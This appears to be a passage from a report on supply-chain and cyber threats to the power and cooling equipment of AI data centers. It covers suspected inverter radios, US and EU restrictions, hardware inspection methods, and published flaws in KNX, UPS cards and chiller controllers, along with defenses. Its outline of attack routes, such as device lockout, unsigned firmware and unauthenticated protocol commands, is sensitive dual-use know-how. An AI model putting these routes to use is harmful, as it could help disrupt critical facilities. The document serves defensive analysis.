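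The officials' finding was broader and less dramatic. An interagency group convened by the White House determined that month that foreign-made inverters pose an unacceptable risk. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC, 2026), which authorizes electronic equipment for sale, quoted the group's main reasons, which are that inverters in general can be accessed remotely and that foreign firms could use this access to switch them off or collect data. *Foreign Inverter Ban* (Martin, 2026) quotes a further passage on the danger that manufacturers, particularly in China, could cut off solar plants or push extra power into the grid. These reasons would apply even if the manuals listed every radio in every inverter, so the finding does not confirm the 2025 story.

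The government may have had good reasons to say nothing. Naming a model would alert its manufacturer and anyone else who might exploit it, and in 2025 the administration was trying to improve relations with Beijing. But by July 2026 it was defending a ban, and a single documented example would have strengthened its case. Its silence is mild evidence that the discoveries were less clear-cut than the story implied.

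### What manufacturers can already do without a hidden part

Manufacturers can access their inverters remotely without a hidden communication device. Just Security reports that in 2024 a Chinese manufacturer remotely disabled inverters across the United States and left them unusable. The article does not give the number of inverters or a motive, and it does not suggest that the manufacturer used a hidden radio. An unnamed European inverter maker told PV Tech that it was "very clear inverter companies could switch off the grid if they want to".

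Outsiders can often get into solar equipment as well. Just Security cites a 2025 study that found nearly 35,000 solar devices from 42 vendors exposed to the internet, and a later analysis that found 93 security flaws in the products of 17 manufacturers. About a third of the flaws were serious enough to give an attacker full control. In 2024 intruders got into power plants through a flaw in solar monitoring software and used the equipment to help steal money from bank accounts, but they apparently had no interest in interfering with electricity generation.

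At a solar farm with an internet connection, a hidden radio would therefore add little to what a manufacturer or a competent intruder can already do. It would matter more at an isolated campus, where the operator can unplug the documented links and refuse remote service. Those precautions would prevent a repeat of the 2024 shutdown, but they would not disable a radio that nobody knows about. Isolation is thus least effective against hidden radios, which are also the least proven of these routes.

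### Restrictions in Europe and the United States

The European Commission acted before Washington did, deciding in May 2026 to ban Chinese-made inverters from energy projects that receive public money, according to The Standard's *US working on ban targeting Chinese energy inverters sources say*. Alper and McFarlane report that the EU is also considering a revision of its Cybersecurity Act that could blacklist some Chinese suppliers. A Commission spokesperson told them that the proposal names no country but provides a way to identify countries that pose a risk.

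In the United States, the White House told the Commerce Department in the summer of 2025 to draft a quick ban, but the effort stalled during the detente with Beijing. Congress meanwhile barred the Defense Department from buying inverters made by Chinese companies. The European decision helped revive the wider ban, according to Alper and McFarlane's sources. On July 28, 2026, the FCC added foreign-made inverters to its Covered List. New models of listed equipment cannot get the authorization that most electronic devices need before anyone may import or sell them.

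Under the listing, companies may still import and sell models that already have authorization, and owners may keep using what they have, according to an FCC fact sheet. The word "ban" therefore greatly overstates the listing's effect. Nobody has named the inverters in the Reuters story, so they could still be on the market. The government had little room to be stricter, because companies based in the United States accounted for only 7 percent of the country's inverter shipments in 2020, according to government figures that Martin quotes.

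A manufacturer can apply for an exemption. According to Stoel Rives' *It Happened* (2026), an analysis by a law firm with energy clients, applicants must disclose their owners, list the origin of every component and commit to a plan for manufacturing in the United States. The application does not involve a security test, and nobody audits the code or checks whether an outsider could control the device. The parts list could in principle expose an unexplained radio, but the manufacturer writes the list and could leave the radio out.

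The definition of "foreign-produced" also does little to exclude a small hidden part. An inverter counts as domestic if it is made in a factory in the United States and American components account for more than 65 percent of its total component cost. A communication module is a very small share of a large inverter's cost, so an American-made unit could contain a Chinese module and still easily qualify as domestic. Industry critics made a similar point about a later order on grid equipment. Trabish (2026) reported in *Trump ban on foreign grid components sparks industry concern over cost, practicality* that they supported the order's aim but wanted it to restrict equipment based on its functions and capabilities rather than its origin.

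President Trump signed that order on August 26, 2026. The White House's *Declaring a National Emergency to Secure the United States Bulk-Power System* (2026) covers the high-voltage grid and the plants that supply it. It prohibits buying or installing new foreign equipment that the energy secretary judges too risky. Reed Smith's *Executive Order 14420 Restricts Foreign Equipment in the U.S. Bulk-Power System* (2026) notes that China is among the countries covered. Unlike the FCC listing, the order also covers equipment already in service. According to Steptoe's *Executive Order 14420 national emergency declaration imposes new restrictions* (2026), the secretary must identify risky equipment on the grid and recommend measures such as isolating, monitoring or replacing it.

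The executive order's effect depends largely on rules that the Energy Department has yet to write. According to Derentz, Willey and Bazilian (2026), in *What the US executive order on bulk-power systems gets right*, the department has 120 days to produce a draft, which puts the deadline in late December 2026. They write that the order covers dozens of categories of equipment, including energy storage and control and safety equipment.

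Xinhua's *China says U.S. FCC's "Covered List" expansion discriminates against Chinese products* (2026) reported that China's Commerce Ministry demanded in July that the United States revoke the FCC listing and threatened countermeasures, while ESS News' *Chinese inverter and BESS makers stress compliance as US restrictions widen* (2026) describes the manufacturers' response as largely cautious.

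### Inverters and batteries at a data center

Some data centers have solar panels on the roof or on land nearby, and their inverters are much like the ones in the Reuters story. Losing these inverters would seldom matter, because the panels supply only a small part of a large campus's power and the grid or generators would make up the difference.

Battery storage is a more serious concern. AI campuses increasingly install it in large outdoor containers, and much of the supply is Chinese. Rystad Energy's *US executive order targets Chinese grid hardware* (2026) forecasts that the August order will disrupt supplies of battery storage, including storage for AI data centers, more than supplies of the transformers and switchgear it targeted. The forecast is about trade, but it shows how much these projects depend on the suppliers now under suspicion. A compromised battery that disconnected itself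 might do no visible harm until the grid failed and the site needed it.

The UPS is the inverter that the servers depend on most directly. In the common design described earlier, all of their power passes through it, so a shutdown command could cut their power even while the grid is working normally. Many units have a bypass that sends incoming power straight to the servers when the inverter stops, but this may not help if the compromised controller also runs the bypass. Nobody has publicly reported a hidden radio in a data center UPS.

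US rules nevertheless focus less on UPS units than on solar inverters. The July listing covered any inverter with certain kinds of remote connection, which on its face would have included many UPS units. On August 20 the FCC narrowed it to inverters that run in parallel with the grid and sometimes send power back to it. Casper (2026), in *FCC Narrows Covered List Restrictions on Foreign Power Inverters*, notes that the same notice tightened the rule for the inverters still on the list by counting wired as well as wireless connections. A UPS ordinarily sends no power back to the grid, so most units now appear to fall outside the rule, although the notice does not mention them. A campus battery that sells power to the utility would probably be covered.

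The FCC was following the Department of Defense, which reasoned that a fault in an inverter with no connection to the grid is "limited to local impacts which can generally be managed on a local system level". That reasoning is sensible if the aim is to prevent blackouts, but on an AI campus a local impact may stop the whole training run. The August order (Federal Register, 2026) has more about AI and lists data centers and AI among the reasons an attack on the power system would now do more damage, but it addresses the grid that feeds the campus rather than the cabinets on site.

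### What a radio could do at a shielded site

Some secure buildings have rooms with continuous metal in the walls, floor and ceiling to block radio waves. A cellular radio in such a room could not reach a phone mast, so nobody outside could send it commands or receive its data. It might still exchange signals with another device in the same room. Otherwise it could do only what its makers had programmed beforehand, a limit that Stuxnet's developers also faced.

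Shielding is expensive, so an operator protecting a model from theft would naturally shield the server rooms first. Battery containers, transformers, generators and cooling towers mostly stand outdoors, where they can shed heat and technicians can reach them. A radio in a battery container next to a shielded hall could receive a shutdown command as easily as one at a solar farm, if it had phone coverage.

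An attacker who controlled a battery through a radio in its controller could not normally copy the AI model from there, because a battery has no data connection to the servers. But at a site that had joined its facility and compute networks, the radio might provide a way around the air gap for theft as well as sabotage.

Staff who monitor radio signals around the site would have a fair chance of noticing a cellular radio, because it has to transmit to the phone network before anyone can reach it. They would be much less likely to notice a receiver that never transmits, or a cellular radio that stays switched off until a set date. Someone would probably have to open the cabinet and compare its contents with the parts list to find either of those.

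## Finding rogue components by teardown and parts lists

Finding an undeclared part in a cabinet requires opening it and accounting for everything inside. Experts reportedly found radios in Chinese-made inverters through this kind of inspection. The US Department of Energy has run an inspection program called Cyber Testing for Resilient Industrial Control Systems (CyTRICS) at six of its national laboratories since 2018. The program gives the public a fairly good idea of what inspection involves, although the laboratories are mostly looking for something other than implants.

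### What the laboratories test, and for whom

*CyTRICS Impact-Based Prioritization Process* (Warner, Skelton, O'Neil et al., 2023) gives the CyTRICS program's main purpose as finding "common mode vulnerabilities", weaknesses that many installations share, and reporting them to the manufacturer before an attacker can use them. The program's laboratories test the hardware, firmware and software of energy control equipment, such as protective relays and PLCs, and record the parts inside. A design flaw is present in every unit, so testing one unit is enough. An implant added to only a few units is much harder to find this way, because the tested unit may not contain it.

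Manufacturers join voluntarily. The program's website, Idaho National Laboratory's *Cyber Testing for Resilient Industrial Control Systems (CyTRICS)*, lists Hitachi Energy, Rockwell Automation, Schneider Electric and Schweitzer Engineering Laboratories as partners, and the laboratory has also announced work with GE Vernova and Westinghouse. Some of these companies also supply data centers. Schneider makes UPS units and building controls, and Rockwell makes PLCs, so a flaw that CyTRICS finds in a grid product may also get fixed on an AI campus.

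None of the six partners is Chinese, so they do not include the suppliers that worry US officials most. Partners also provide equipment for the tests. This equipment is adequate for studying a design, but an insider at a partner company who had planted an implant could make sure the laboratory received a clean unit.

### How the program chooses equipment

Testing is slow and expensive, so CyTRICS ranks products before it tests them. Warner and colleagues describe a panel of experts who score each product from 1 to 5 on nine factors. A formula combines the factors into three sub-scores and then into one number:

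Score = 0.39 × impact + 0.39 × prevalence + 0.22 × technical characteristics

Impact is the worst harm that misuse of the product could do to the energy supply, people or the environment. On the electricity scale, a product scores 5 if its misuse alone could black out a wide area for days, and 3 if it could cause only a local outage. Prevalence depends mostly on market share or the number of units in use, whichever gives the higher score. The technical sub-score rises with network connections, complexity and the amount of machinery the product controls.

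Suppose a company sells a controller for backup generators to a few hundred large sites, and the controller sends diagnostic data to the manufacturer. At worst, the controller can cause a local outage, so its impact score is 3. Its market share is small and its service life is about ten years, so its prevalence score is 2.2. Its technical score might be 4, which would make its overall score 2.9. Control software for a regional transmission network, with more than a quarter of its market, would score about 4.7. The formula makes sense for protecting the grid, but it puts equipment whose failure would stop only one campus far down the list. Chillers and building management systems are not energy-sector equipment, so they would not normally be candidates.

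Officials can override the score if the equipment supplies energy to a site that matters to national security, such as a military base. An AI campus might qualify if the government considered it important enough. Officials can also override the score based on intelligence that someone has compromised a product's supply chain or built malicious functions into the product. Warner and colleagues note that the report on a product may leave such reasons out.

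The department later asked for additional criteria, after attackers hid malicious code in updates to SolarWinds Orion, a widely used network management product. The attack came to light in December 2020. *Prioritizing ICS Beachhead Systems for Cyber Vulnerability Testing* describes an effort to identify products that an attacker would likely choose as a first way in. That effort would favor widely distributed software more than specialized hardware.

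### On the laboratory bench

Idaho National Laboratory's *Cybersecurity Research and Assessment* (2023) describes how the laboratory examines control equipment in general, and the lab's work for CyTRICS is probably similar. Staff first set up the equipment as a customer would, with its normal software and manuals, and learn which functions and connections the manufacturer has declared.

They then take the equipment apart, photographing each stage, until every circuit board is out of the case. They look up the datasheet for every component they can identify and confirm every communication port. Next they trace the connections between the processor and the other components. This step would have supplied the wiring details missing from the inverter story.

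Photographs show only the surface of a board. Securing Hardware's *Do I Have a Hardware Implant?*, a guide to checking a suspect board, recommends X-raying the whole board and comparing the image with the manufacturer's layout drawings. For any extra part, it advises reading the markings, measuring the signals while the board is running, and then removing the part, opening its package and comparing the chip inside with a known good one. Two Six Technologies, a security contractor, also uses CT scans, which can show a board's inner layers. Photographs and X-rays leave a board in working order, so a buyer could in principle use them on every control board it receives. Removing and opening chips destroys them, so the buyer can do this only to a sample.

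The Idaho staff also copy the firmware from the equipment's memory chips, or ask the manufacturer for the source code. They look for programming errors, poorly protected passwords, hidden ways to log in, and undisclosed wireless functions. Meanwhile, other researchers attack the intact equipment over its network connections, as an outsider would.

Besides taking the equipment apart, engineers can run it in a shielded room and record any radio signals it emits. The shielding blocks signals from phone masts and office Wi-Fi that could drown out a faint transmission. A radio may stay silent throughout the test, so engineers still need to check the boards for antennas and radio chips.

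The hardest case for all these methods is a genuine chip with altered firmware. It has the right markings, sits in the right place and looks normal under X-ray. Inspectors can catch it by comparing its firmware with a trusted copy, but they need the manufacturer's cooperation and a chip with readable memory. If the attacker altered the code at the manufacturer, the trusted copy contains the same alteration. Inspectors then have to work out what the code does, and a few malicious lines among hundreds of thousands may look like an ordinary mistake.

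### What the program keeps private

The CyTRICS website describes the program's methods but gives no test results. When a laboratory finds a new flaw, it tells the manufacturer first, so that a fix is ready before attackers learn of the flaw. The Department of Energy's *Cybersecurity Testing for Resilient Industrial Control Systems* says that findings and parts lists go into a database for the participating laboratories, equipment vendors and industry stakeholders. Idaho National Laboratory sends reports on its own assessments only to the manufacturer or the organization that sponsored the work.

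Secrecy of this kind is normal for security flaws, and manufacturers would be less willing to take part without it. It also means that outsiders can infer little from the lack of published reports of implants, because the laboratories may have found some and told only the owners and the intelligence agencies. To benefit from the program, an AI company would need access to the database, which it might not get because it is an electricity customer rather than an energy company.

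### What a hardware bill of materials lists

A buyer without a laboratory can ask the manufacturer for a hardware bill of materials (HBOM), a list of a product's physical components and their suppliers. CISA's *A Hardware Bill of Materials (HBOM) Framework for Supply Chain Risk Management* (2023) proposes a common format developed by a task force of government agencies and technology companies. For each component, the list can give the type, part number, version, maker and place of manufacture. For a chip, it can name the factory that made the silicon and the company that packaged and tested it.

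The framework recommends a separate parts list for any ready-made assembly in a product, such as a communications board. Without one, a manufacturer could truthfully list "communications board" and never mention the cellular module on it. CISA warns that key information may be hidden at the assembly level and tells buyers to make sure the list is detailed enough.

Buyers can use a hardware bill of materials (HBOM) to check for banned suppliers, shortages and components with known security problems. These checks cover only the parts that the manufacturer has declared. If investigators found that a certain cellular module was malicious, an operator with good HBOMs could identify every cabinet containing it within minutes, without having to open the cabinets.

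Finding a component that the manufacturer left off the parts list, or that someone added later, requires opening the product, listing the parts inside and comparing the two lists. Idaho National Laboratory's *Cyber Testing for Resilient Industrial Control Systems (CyTRICS)* (2025) includes a diagram for comparing two parts lists in this way. Two Six Technologies builds parts lists from photographs of bare boards, using a database of component images.

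The comparison will also produce false alarms. Manufacturers often buy the same component from several suppliers and switch between them when one runs short, and CISA's format has a field for each supplier's share. A mismatch is therefore a reason to ask the manufacturer for an explanation. An extra part with an antenna is much more suspicious than a different brand of capacitor (a simple part that stores charge), which will nearly always be innocent.

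The framework does little about altered firmware. It has fields for the firmware's version and provider but, in CISA's words, "stops short of proposing a framework for examining the provenance" of the code. An altered copy could carry the same version number, and the HBOM would still be accurate. The framework is also voluntary, and CISA left open what right a customer has to receive an HBOM. The builder of a large campus can require HBOMs in its purchase contracts, but a small customer would find that harder.

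### How many units an operator would have to open

Suppose a fraction *p* of a product's units contain an implant, and an inspector opens *n* of them at random. If inspection never misses an implant, the chance of finding at least one is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

| Units with an implant | Units inspected | Chance of finding at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 29 | 95% |
| 1 in 100 | 100 | 63% |
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 95% |
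| 1 in 2,000 | 100 | 5% |
| 1 in 2,000 | 5,990 | 95% |

In the second row, each inspection has a 99% chance of turning up a clean unit, so the chance of missing the implants in a hundred inspections is 0.99^100, or about 37%. A 95% chance of finding at least one implant takes about 3/*p* inspections.

The formula applies to a very large supply of units. If a campus owns 2,000 and one contains an implant, the chance of finding it is the share of units that the inspector opens. Opening 100 units again gives a 5% chance, but a 95% chance requires opening 1,900, and almost nobody would take apart that much new equipment.

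Inspectors can also miss implants in the units they open. If one unit in 100 is altered and inspectors recognize only half the implants they examine, 100 inspections have a 39% chance of finding at least one, compared with 63% if they recognized every implant. Reaching a 95% chance would take 598 inspections. For a well-made firmware alteration, the recognition rate may be close to zero, and opening more units would hardly help.

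These numbers are more encouraging for a campus than they look, because an attacker who wants to stop the whole site has to overcome its backup equipment. If the cooling can keep up after losing a tenth of its pumps, altering one pump in 2,000 won't stop the site. The attacker would have to alter more than a tenth of them, and 29 random inspections would probably find one. Sampling works much less well for equipment that can cause a large outage on its own, such as a main transformer or a controller that runs many pumps. But a site has few of these, so the operator can inspect them all.

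An attacker might alter only the units bound for one customer. A laboratory that bought the same model on the open market would then find nothing, however many it opened. To guard against this, a campus has to sample units from its own deliveries and choose them after they arrive, so that the supplier cannot know which ones an inspector will open.

### The transformer that went to Sandia

The best-known inspection of a single piece of Chinese power equipment has produced no official public finding. In 2017 the Western Area Power Administration (WAPA), part of the Energy Department, ordered a 500,000-pound transformer for its Ault substation in Colorado from the Chinese company Jiangsu Huapeng for nearly $3 million. Before the ship carrying it reached Houston in August 2019, WAPA told the company to cancel the delivery and installation, according to Vice's *The Mysterious Case of the Missing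 250-Ton Chinese Power Transformer*. WAPA then sent the transformer to Sandia National Laboratories in New Mexico.

The diversion became public in May 2020, weeks after President Trump signed an order restricting foreign grid equipment. *Trump's grid order blindsides electricity sector* (Behr and Vasquez, 2020) cites sources who said that the Energy Department had wanted the transformer tested and that the tests had taken place. The suspect part was reportedly a monitor that detects deterioration in the insulating oil. Jiangsu Huapeng's American representative said that the electronic accessories came from US and British manufacturers. If so, the country on the transformer's nameplate did not show where the suspect electronics came from, although someone could still have tampered with them in the Chinese factory.

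Officials would not say what Sandia found. WAPA's chief executive told Vice that the information was too sensitive to release because it concerned critical infrastructure. Alrich (2020) quotes a Wall Street Journal report in which people with limited knowledge of the case said that officials probably suspected hidden functions in the electronics. These sources did not know whether anyone had found any. An industrial security specialist claimed that a backdoor had prompted the order, but offered no evidence and was in no position to know firsthand. Experts from the SANS Institute, a security training organization, and the head of Dragos gave the claim a credibility score of zero.

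In July 2021 a better-placed source, Latham Saddler, made a similar claim. Saddler, a former director of intelligence programs at the National Security Council, said the laboratory had found added hardware with "the ability for somebody in China to switch it off". Mabee, in *Chinese transformer threat now confirmed*, treats this as conclusive and adds that a US intelligence report also recognized the danger, but the passage he quotes from that report is about the risks of Chinese grid components in general. Saddler's former post makes his claim worth taking seriously, but the quoted remark does not identify the part or explain how it worked.

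Other evidence mildly suggests otherwise. Bardin (2021) told the Energy Department in a public comment that a large Chinese-made transformer was already running at the same Ault substation. If Sandia had found a remote off switch, the department would have had good reason to disconnect that transformer, although its staff may have checked it or replaced its electronics. Industry officials told Behr and Vasquez that the government had never warned the major power companies. Many owners would have needed a warning, since a department official quoted in Mabee's (2021) complaint to the federal energy regulator counted more than 200 Chinese transformers imported in ten years. Sandia probably found nothing that officials considered an urgent danger to those owners, but Saddler's account remains possible.

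### The Supermicro story

In the other well-known case, Bloomberg Businessweek reported in October 2018 that Chinese agents had added tiny chips to server circuit boards made in China for Supermicro, an American company. The magazine relied on 17 anonymous sources and said the boards had reached almost 30 companies, including Apple and Amazon.

Apple, Amazon and Supermicro denied Bloomberg's story in unusual detail. The US Department of Homeland Security and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said they had no reason to doubt Apple's and Amazon's denials. All three companies had a commercial interest in denying the story, but detailed false statements would have exposed them to shareholder lawsuits. Bloomberg stood by its reporting and published a second article in 2021 with further allegations, which Supermicro also denied.

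Supermicro hired an outside firm to examine a sample of its boards, including the model in the story, and announced in December 2018 that the firm had found no malicious hardware. This would be good evidence against malicious chips in a large share of the boards, but weaker evidence against an attack on selected customers, because a general sample might contain none of their boards.

The magazine's sources could have shown that the implant was real by giving one altered board to an independent laboratory, whereas the company could never inspect enough boards to prove that none existed. Nobody has publicly produced an altered board in eight years, although the story described chips in the servers of many companies. The story's main claim was therefore probably wrong, even though adding a chip to a board is technically possible. An operator that finds a suspicious part in its own equipment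 could avoid a similar stalemate by preserving the unit and letting a second laboratory examine it.

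## Weaknesses found in building controllers and backup power cards

An attacker who finds an ordinary weakness in genuine equipment doesn't need an implant. In 2021 somebody disabled more than three-quarters of the controllers in a German office building by misusing a security feature that came with them. The building had hundreds of these small devices for its lights, shutters, heating and ventilation, all based on KNX, a building automation standard common in Europe. According to Dark Reading's *Lights Out* (2021), for several weeks the only way to turn on the lights was to flip the central circuit breakers by hand. *House of Br1cks*, a presentation by Eberstaller, who helped restore the system, adds that a dentist's equipment failed for lack of compressed air.

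### Why nobody could reset the devices

KNX devices have an optional password that prevents unauthorized changes, but nobody had set it in this building. The intruders apparently got in through a connection left open to the internet. They erased the devices' programs and set their own password, which stopped the engineering firm that had built the system from reloading the programs or resetting the devices. The manufacturers couldn't recover the password and recommended replacing the devices, which would have cost more than $100,000.

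In October 2021 the engineering firm sent four of the locked devices to Limes Security, an Austrian company that specializes in industrial control systems. Trying every possible password would have taken over a year because the devices respond so slowly. Some of the chips blocked any attempt to read their memory, but one did not, and Limes found the password stored there in plain text. The password worked on all four devices. The engineering firm still had copies of the original programs and got the building running again within 30 minutes of getting the password.

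The recovery depended on luck, because the chip was unprotected and the intruders had used one password for the whole building. A more careful attacker might have set a different password on each device, which Peter Panholzer of Limes told Dark Reading would have made recovery much harder.

Nobody has publicly identified the intruders or their motive. They left no ransom note, and the devices kept no logs. In December 2021 a second European firm told Limes about a very similar attack. The firm believed the intruders had used a network gateway that builders had installed for construction and forgotten to remove. AI campuses often stay under construction for years while their first halls are running, so a forgotten gateway could easily connect a supposedly isolated facility network to the outside.

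CISA's *KNX Protocol* (2023) warned that owners might have no way to reset a locked device. The attacks have continued, and in July 2026 CISA added the weakness to its list of actively exploited vulnerabilities. Inside Lighting's *U.S. Issues Cybersecurity Warning for Building Automation Protocol* (2026) reports that no software patch exists because the weakness is in the standard itself. Scans still find more than 16,000 potentially vulnerable systems on the internet, mostly in Germany, Austria and Switzerland.

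KNX is uncommon in the United States, and Eberstaller found that most similar devices have some kind of factory reset, so the same attack would probably fail on a typical American campus. Buyers can make sure of this by choosing products that authorized users can return to their original state, as recommended in US government purchasing guidance posted by the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3).

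The German case is still evidence that an attacker who only wants an outage needs to know far less about a site than Stuxnet's developers did. The intruders evidently understood KNX, but they wiped and locked whatever they could reach.

### Claroty's research on data center equipment

In June 2026 the security company Claroty announced flaws in two products widely used in data centers. Its *New Research Reveals Vulnerabilities in Data Center Equipment* (2026) warns of "devastating impacts" if attackers fully exploited them. Claroty sells protection for such equipment, so it has a commercial reason to emphasize the danger. However, the manufacturers accepted the findings and fixed the flaws before the announcement.

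One of the products is a network card from Vertiv, a large American supplier, that lets staff monitor and control a UPS over the network. In *Attacking UPS Network Cards to Take Down Data Centers*, Claroty describes how its researchers bypassed the card's login and changed its settings. An attacker with that access could switch off the UPS's output, cutting power to everything it supplies. A second flaw might have let an attacker run their own software on the card.

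The researchers tested less than the title suggests. They could not afford a UPS, so they bought a used card, powered it on a workbench, changed the password and logged in. Claroty also writes that they could shut off devices connected to a UPS, but the test it describes included neither a UPS nor any such devices. The claim is plausible because the shutdown command is a normal function of the product. A room-sized UPS's response may depend on its settings and on whether a bypass takes over.

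CISA's *Vertiv Liebert RDU101 and UNITY* (2025) rated both flaws 9.8 out of 10 for severity and listed the updates that fix them. CISA knew of no attacks that used the flaws. It published the notice in May 2025, so operators had more than a year to install the updates before Claroty's announcement.

The other product is a controller that coordinates a building's cooling equipment, made by the American manufacturer Trane. Claroty's *Turning Up the Heat* reports that an attacker could take full control of it through a remote support service meant for Trane's own staff. This was the most serious flaw, but it affects only sites that have turned on the service, which is off by default. Other flaws did not depend on the service. One let an outsider crash the controller's main program, and another let anyone who could reach the controller communicate with connected equipment without logging in.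 Trane released a corrected version in March 2026.

The published research shows that an attacker could take over the controller, but it describes no test on a working chiller. Zaltzman, one of the Claroty researchers, went further when advertising a talk on this work, saying that an attack on the controller could cause "proper meltdowns to the entire data center". The chillers' own controls and cutouts might limit the harm, and the effect on the servers depends on how quickly they heat up once cooling stops.

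### What the survey measured

Claroty's *State of CPS Security*, published in the summer of 2026, covers more than 750,000 devices in what the company calls some of the world's biggest data centers. It found that 88 percent of BMS devices communicate over insecure protocols, which generally don't encrypt messages or verify who sent them. Fewer than 1 percent of the BMS devices were directly exposed to the internet, but many more were one step away from a system with a risky outside connection.

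| Equipment | One step from an internet-exposed system | Using insecure protocols | Running outdated firmware |
|---|---|---|---|
| BMS | 14% | 88% | 40% |
| Power monitoring | 20% | 82% | 59% |
| UPS | Not given | 86% | 23% |
| Cooling equipment | 33% | Not given | Not given |
| Power distribution units | 41% | Not given | Not given |

Claroty does not say how many sites the devices came from or how it chose them. They probably belong to its customers, who may be more careful than other operators or may have hired Claroty because they had problems. Claroty also puts the number of BMS devices at 39,335 in one place and 66,395 in another, without explaining the difference. The 88 percent figure is still believable because the protocols in question are standard throughout the industry. It indicates how easily an intruder already on the network could issue commands, but not how likely an intruder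 is to get onto the network.

Claims that attackers have already broken in are harder to judge. The survey cites a report by the threat intelligence company Vecert that Killnet, a Russian hacktivist group, attacked a French data center and a backup power supplier in April 2026. Killnet said it had access to 120,000 UPS units on 6,000 networks, but it has an incentive to exaggerate, and Claroty mentions no resulting power cut.

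*An Invisible Attack Surface*, by the security vendor TrendAI, reports 6,300 internet-reachable control devices within a kilometer of more than 1,000 US data centers. Many of the devices may belong to neighboring buildings, so this is weak evidence about the data centers themselves.

### TLStorm and unsigned firmware

In March 2022, before Claroty's findings, the security company Armis announced three serious flaws in the Smart-UPS line from APC, a Schneider Electric brand. Armis' *TLStorm* explains that two of them affected the connection between newer units and Schneider's cloud service. An attacker could pose as that service and take over a UPS from the internet without anyone at the site doing anything.

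The third flaw affected nearly the whole product line. Schneider did not sign its firmware, so a UPS could not reliably confirm that an update came from the manufacturer. Attackers could install their own firmware over the internet, the local network or, on most models, from a USB stick. In its laboratory, Armis used the flaws to take over a unit remotely and make it give off smoke. Schneider issued patches.

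TLStorm demonstrated more than Claroty's later work on the Vertiv card, because Armis physically damaged a real UPS through its software. But that UPS was a Smart-UPS, and those units mostly protect a rack or a small server room. Large UPS units have different electronics and protective devices, so the experiment does not show that an attacker could burn one.

Many attackers don't need flaws this sophisticated. IT Chronicles' *Is Your Data Center Uninterruptible Power Supply Exposed* reports that CISA and the Department of Energy also warned in March 2022 about attackers accessing UPS units whose owners had never changed the factory password.

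### Why older protocols accept commands from any device

Much building and power equipment communicates using BACnet or Modbus, protocols designed decades ago for closed systems. The devices were connected only to each other, so anyone who could send a message was presumably already inside the plant room. A command to change a temperature target therefore needs little more than the device's address and the new value, and the controller has no way to check who sent it.

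That assumption became less safe when manufacturers adapted the protocols to run over ordinary computer networks. Brandstetter (2017), in *(in)security in building automation*, warned that the newer versions of BACnet and KNX made building systems much easier to attack. Limes Security, which Brandstetter co-founded, restored the German office building four years later.

An intruder on an unprotected network can stop a pump by sending the same command the building management system would send, without exploiting any software flaw. The intruder can also alter sensor readings on their way to the control room. Stuxnet had to take over the controllers at Natanz to falsify readings, but here an attacker may only need to intercept the messages.

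Secure versions of several industrial protocols have existed for more than twenty years, according to CISA guidance quoted by MeriTalk in February 2026. CISA interviewed operators in sectors such as water, energy and chemicals to find out why so few use them. Help Net Security's *Why secure OT protocols still struggle to catch on* summarizes their answers. Upgrading a component to support secure communication can cost as much as the component itself. Operators also worry that an expired digital certificate could block a critical safety message, or that the extra checks could delay messages that must arrive within 3 milliseconds.

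These objections are weaker for a new AI campus. It has no old equipment to replace, and the 3-millisecond limit applies to certain electrical protection messages, while a cooling loop can usually tolerate a much longer delay. Someone would still have to manage the certificates, and operators told CISA that it is often unclear whether this is the job of the staff who run the equipment or the security team. An isolated site would also have to renew certificates without contacting an outside service.

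Firmware updates are slow for similar reasons. Updating a UPS or BMS controller requires planned downtime, and a failed update could cause the outage that the equipment is there to prevent. A site with spare capacity can update one unit at a time, which is safer but takes longer. Staff at an isolated campus have to carry each patch in, and they may decide that isolation makes a patch unnecessary. That is reasonable if the flaw is in a cloud connection they have already unplugged, but not if it can be exploited over the local network.

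### Which weaknesses survive an air gap

An air gap's effect depends on whether it covers the facility network or only the servers. The table is based on the assumption that nobody has patched the flaws.

| Weakness | Only the servers are isolated | The facility network is isolated too |
|---|---|---|
| TLStorm's cloud connection flaws | Usable from the internet | Blocked |
| Vertiv card and Trane controller flaws | Usable if the devices are online or an intruder gets onto their network | Usable only from inside the site |
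| KNX lockout | Usable if the system is online | Usable only from inside the site |
| Commands that nobody authenticates | Usable from any device on the network | Usable from any device on the network |
| Unsigned firmware | Usable over the internet, the local network or USB | Usable over the local network or USB |
| Infected service laptop | Usable | Usable |

Isolating the facility network would have stopped the intruders in Germany and would address most of the survey's findings about nearby internet connections. *Setting or activating the BCU key by a "Cyber Attack"* (2022), a bulletin from the KNX device manufacturer ABB, says owners can avoid such attacks "very easily" by never connecting the system directly to the internet. That is right about remote intruders, but CISA points out that someone with physical access can lock a device the same way even if it has no network connection.

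Service laptops remain the most realistic way in. Stuxnet spread from infected laptops to controllers. Claroty's *Evil PLC Attack* shows that malware can also spread the other way, from a compromised controller to an engineer's computer and then to any other controllers the engineer connects to. A technician could pick up malware at a poorly protected factory and bring it to an AI campus on the next visit.

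### Defenses

Claroty mainly recommends putting the BMS on its own network, away from office computers and other equipment. Operators often do this by configuring shared network switches to keep groups of devices apart. This is cheap but relies on the switches being secure, and Armis later found flaws in two manufacturers' switches that could let an attacker break the separation. Separate cables and switches cost more but avoid that problem. Dividing the facility network into sections also helps, because a compromised controller in one hall then can't send commands to the pumps in another.

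Some information still has to pass between networks, and a one-way link can carry it without letting anything back. The link is usually an optical fiber with a transmitter at one end and only a receiver at the other. If it carries temperature readings out of the facility network, a manufacturer can watch for failing parts but can't send commands in through the link.

A link that only sends data out of the facility network protects against sabotage but not against theft. If that network also connects to the servers, someone could use the link to remove a stolen model. An operator worried about both threats would have to keep the facility network separate from the servers or do without the outside link.

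Signed firmware closes the gap that Armis found, because equipment that checks signatures rejects code altered after signing, whether it arrives on a USB stick or a technician's laptop. Signing can also protect everyday commands. CISA advises operators to sign OT messages broadly and to prioritize remote access and firmware uploads. Signing proves who sent a message and that nobody changed it, while leaving the contents readable so staff can still monitor the traffic for faults. Where old equipment cannot sign messages, a gateway can add this protection between sections of the network, but messages beyond the gateway remain exposed.

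If these measures fail, staff need a way to run the equipment without its network. The German office building could manage for weeks with a few circuit breakers. A data center would need valves that people can turn by hand, pumps and fans with switches at the machine, and a manual bypass around the UPS. These controls must not depend on the compromised electronics, and enough trained people have to be on site to use them. An AI hall also has far more equipment to run by hand than the office did, and much less time before it overheats.

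Offline copies of every controller's program would shorten such a period, as they did in Germany. The operator also needs to hold the passwords. The KNX Association now tells installers to set the device password themselves and give it to the building's owner. Eberstaller also recommends adding a logger, so that victims of future attacks can find out what the intruders did.

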